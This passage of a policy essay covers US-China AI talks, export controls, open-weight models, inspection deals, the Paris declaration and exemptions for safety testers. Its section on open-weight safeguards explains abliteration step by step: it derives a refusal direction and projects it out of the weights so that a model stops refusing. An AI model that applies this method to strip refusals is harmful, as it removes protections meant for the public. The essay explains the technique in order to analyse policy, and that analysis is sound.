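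In 2026, however, the talks resumed while the restrictions grew. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to reopen them. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips came into force. Bessent said they agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action.

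Geopolitechs gives two reasons why controls may have helped to bring Washington back to talks with Beijing. If American models have to wait for a safety review, the United States wants Chinese models to wait too, so that China doesn't catch up. And if Washington withholds a model that can find software flaws, criminals may get the same ability from a Chinese model unless Beijing withholds it too. China was reportedly six to twelve months behind Mythos in the spring. On this reasoning, a supplier needs its rival's cooperation to make denial work.

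U.S.-China AI talks have produced little so far. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, no public statement had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will get "a channel rather than a process" if they lack agencies able to evaluate models and follow up.

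The trade setting is another reason for caution. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, talks run by trade negotiators would probably lean towards export controls and the regulation of models. Negotiators could then exchange chips for safety promises, as the second argument recommends, but they could also suspend the incident channel in the next tariff dispute.

Even the most useful parts of cooperation arouse suspicion. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue the talks are worthwhile because they show Washington how far Chinese AI has advanced and where it is vulnerable. Geopolitechs describes a corresponding Chinese fear that joint tests would be used to collect intelligence. Many Chinese analysts also doubt that a government imposing chip controls can propose safety cooperation in good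 faith, and they expect a later Congress or president to abandon whatever the current government signs.

### Open-weight models and their safeguards

When a state switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one, the supplier can no longer cut off its access or monitor its use. The maker of a hosted model can refuse dangerous requests, improve its filters quickly and close the accounts of users who keep trying. Developers can also train open-weight models to refuse such requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training.

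One common method, known as abliteration, needs little computing power. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, or vector. Researchers take the average vector for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones, which gives them a direction that stands roughly for refusal. If r is that direction, scaled to length one, they replace every internal vector x with

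x − (r · x) r

This removes only the part of x that points towards refusal. For example, if r is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). They can then write the change into the weights permanently. The model keeps most of its abilities and stops refusing.

Safeguards on hosted models fail too, as the June jailbreak showed. But Anthropic could reopen Fable 5 with better safeguards, while nobody can recall published weights.

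RUSI expects restrictions on closed models to lead more countries to rely on open weights. It lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in South-East Asia, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. MacCarthy (2026) adds in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Washington will find it harder to persuade other countries to avoid Chinese models now that they know they can lose access to American ones overnight.

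The order probably caused little of the shift, because Chinese models had already won much of OpenRouter's traffic two months before the cut-off. Low prices probably explain most of that. Open weights also have safety benefits, because an institute in a country that no American laboratory would give access to can still examine an open-weight model's internals. The supply of open Chinese models may also shrink. MacCarthy thinks China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, although Moonshot released K3.1 Pro openly in November.

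### Access in return for inspection

The clearest bargain of access for commitments in 2026 is the American deal with the Emirates, which accepted security rules in return for chips. Those rules protect American technology from China but don't require anyone to test what the Emirates' models can do. The deal therefore shows that offering access can secure commitments, but not that it improves safety.

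As a customer, the EU uses access to its market to obtain inspections. A developer that wants to sell a general-purpose model in Europe has to accept the AI Office's powers to examine the model. This only works for a customer large enough that suppliers would not want to lose its business.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but someone can copy a model's weights onto a few disks and leave the original in place. Chips are more like nuclear material because they are physical, countable and hard to make. Checking a model's abilities may require access to its weights and training data. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts consider such access unacceptable but recognise that promises are hard to verify without it.

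Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country such as Sweden gave up a weapon it could have built. Few dependent states could build a frontier model, so a promise not to would be worth little to Washington. They could usefully promise instead to guard their chips, report incidents, keep safeguards in place on the models they host, and let others check that they are doing so.

China's promises would matter most, and it needs American supplies less each year. Bessent said in November that Chinese firms had ordered few of the H200 chips they were now allowed to buy, because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were many years behind. If Beijing would rather wait for Chinese chips than buy American ones, offering chips won't get inspectors into its laboratories. China would be more likely to open its laboratories in exchange for similar access to American ones.

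### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

On 9 November, governments and companies signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Dutch government's published text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies.

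The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share early warnings of serious incidents. Developers agreed to support outside testing "where appropriate" and to keep a way to shut down their models. They also acknowledged the risk from abliteration. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, was a signatory.

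The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, Stanciuc reports. Neither the United States nor China signed, though Bessent took part in the discussion, and Google and Meta didn't sign either. The June order also shows that a letter from the Commerce Department would override, within hours, any promise by OpenAI or Anthropic to admit foreign evaluators. Still, five months after the cut-off, American companies and allied governments were making more commitments to each other, which suggests that trust had not collapsed.

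At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The starting point could be safety measures, a testing regime and basic rules for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that the companies must be accountable too (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

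The appeal is not binding, and it could become so only if the two main supplier states agreed. Its timing still matters to dependent states, because they have more say in rules written at the UN than in a framework that Washington won't publish.

### Exempting testing and cyber defence

Governments have exempted security work from export controls before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict software for breaking into computers. Security researchers protested that the wording would also stop them from telling each other about flaws. In 2017 the group exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to attacks. In 2021 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added a licence exception that lets firms send such tools to most countries, with tighter terms for some governments. A similar exception for frontier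 models would let a future order cut off ordinary customers while named testers and defenders kept access.

Chatham House cites an attack to show why the supplier would benefit. In 2017 a malicious program spread to more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England, until a young British researcher with no official post found a way to switch it off. No government could have put him on a list of trusted partners beforehand.

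A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, which was the worry behind the June order. But access need not be all or nothing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts in a project that Google supported, distinguishes black-box access, in which testers see only a model's answers, from white-box access, in which they see its weights and training data, with grey-box access in between. It lists seven risks, including model theft and accidental exposure, and matches each with controls such as time limits and the narrowest access that will do the job. Much testing of hacking ability requires only answers from a model with its safeguards off, so those testers would never hold a model they could steal outright.

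Belgian relief suggests what else an exemption would need.

| Belgian relief, 1914–19 | An AI exemption |
|---|---|
| Food for civilians only | Testing models and defending the user's own systems only |
| Neutral delegates followed the food | An outside auditor checks logs of how people use the model |
| Germany promised not to seize it | Users promise not to pass on access or working attacks |
| Either side could end it | The supplier can exclude a user who cheats, and must give reasons |

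A supplier will keep such a promise in a crisis only if breaking it would cost more than it gains. Let b be the yearly value of the cooperation to the supplier, including test results and incident alerts. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. By breaking the promise for good, it would lose future cooperation worth

b × d / (1 − d)

Suppose cooperation is worth 10 points a year and d is 0.8. The supplier would then lose 40 points by breaking the promise, so it keeps the promise even if it could gain 25 by breaking it. An administration near the end of its term might put d at 0.6. The loss then falls to 15, and the administration breaks the promise for the same gain of 25.

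Foreign institutes can raise b by finding faults that the supplier's own testers miss, and doing so is probably Britain's best protection. Legislation would help with short-sighted officials, because the Commerce Department could not remove the exemption by letter if Congress had written it into law. A promise from the White House alone would be much weaker, particularly while outsiders don't know whether the August framework already contradicts it.

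### Sharing benefits in return for commitments

Other proposals would give dependent states something in advance. Participants at the Barbados summit wanted governments, companies and charities to fund regional pools of AI chips, so that every country had a basic amount of computing power. Just Security proposes agreements among like-minded states that guarantee access to AI, modelled on the International Energy Agency. MacCarthy would have a neutral body set safety standards on hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Auditors would test every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, against these standards before release, and websites could host only the models that passed. Countries that joined could then accept or refuse foreign models on safety grounds, wherever the models came from.

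The closest nuclear precedent is a fuel bank that the IAEA opened in Kazakhstan in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill a large power reactor once. A country that is keeping to its inspection agreement can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for reasons outside its control and the market can't help. Donors paid the $150 million cost in advance. Because the bank protects states against a cut-off if they accept inspection, they have less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

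An AI version of the bank would be a data centre in a neutral country, stocked with chips and open-weight models, that member states could use after a cut-off. They would qualify by securing their own chips, reporting incidents and admitting inspectors. For the offer to be credible, donors would have to deliver the chips before a crisis and let the bank's staff decide when to release capacity, under written rules. American chip licensing would still be an obstacle. Like a national stock of weights, the bank would guarantee access to adequate AI but not to frontier AI.

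Benefit-sharing also puts few constraints on the developers of the most dangerous models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same flaw. It required inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but required the countries that had them only to negotiate on disarmament. Dependent states could ask for more this time by making their own commitments conditional on American and Chinese developers accepting the same independent testing. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly agreed to that.
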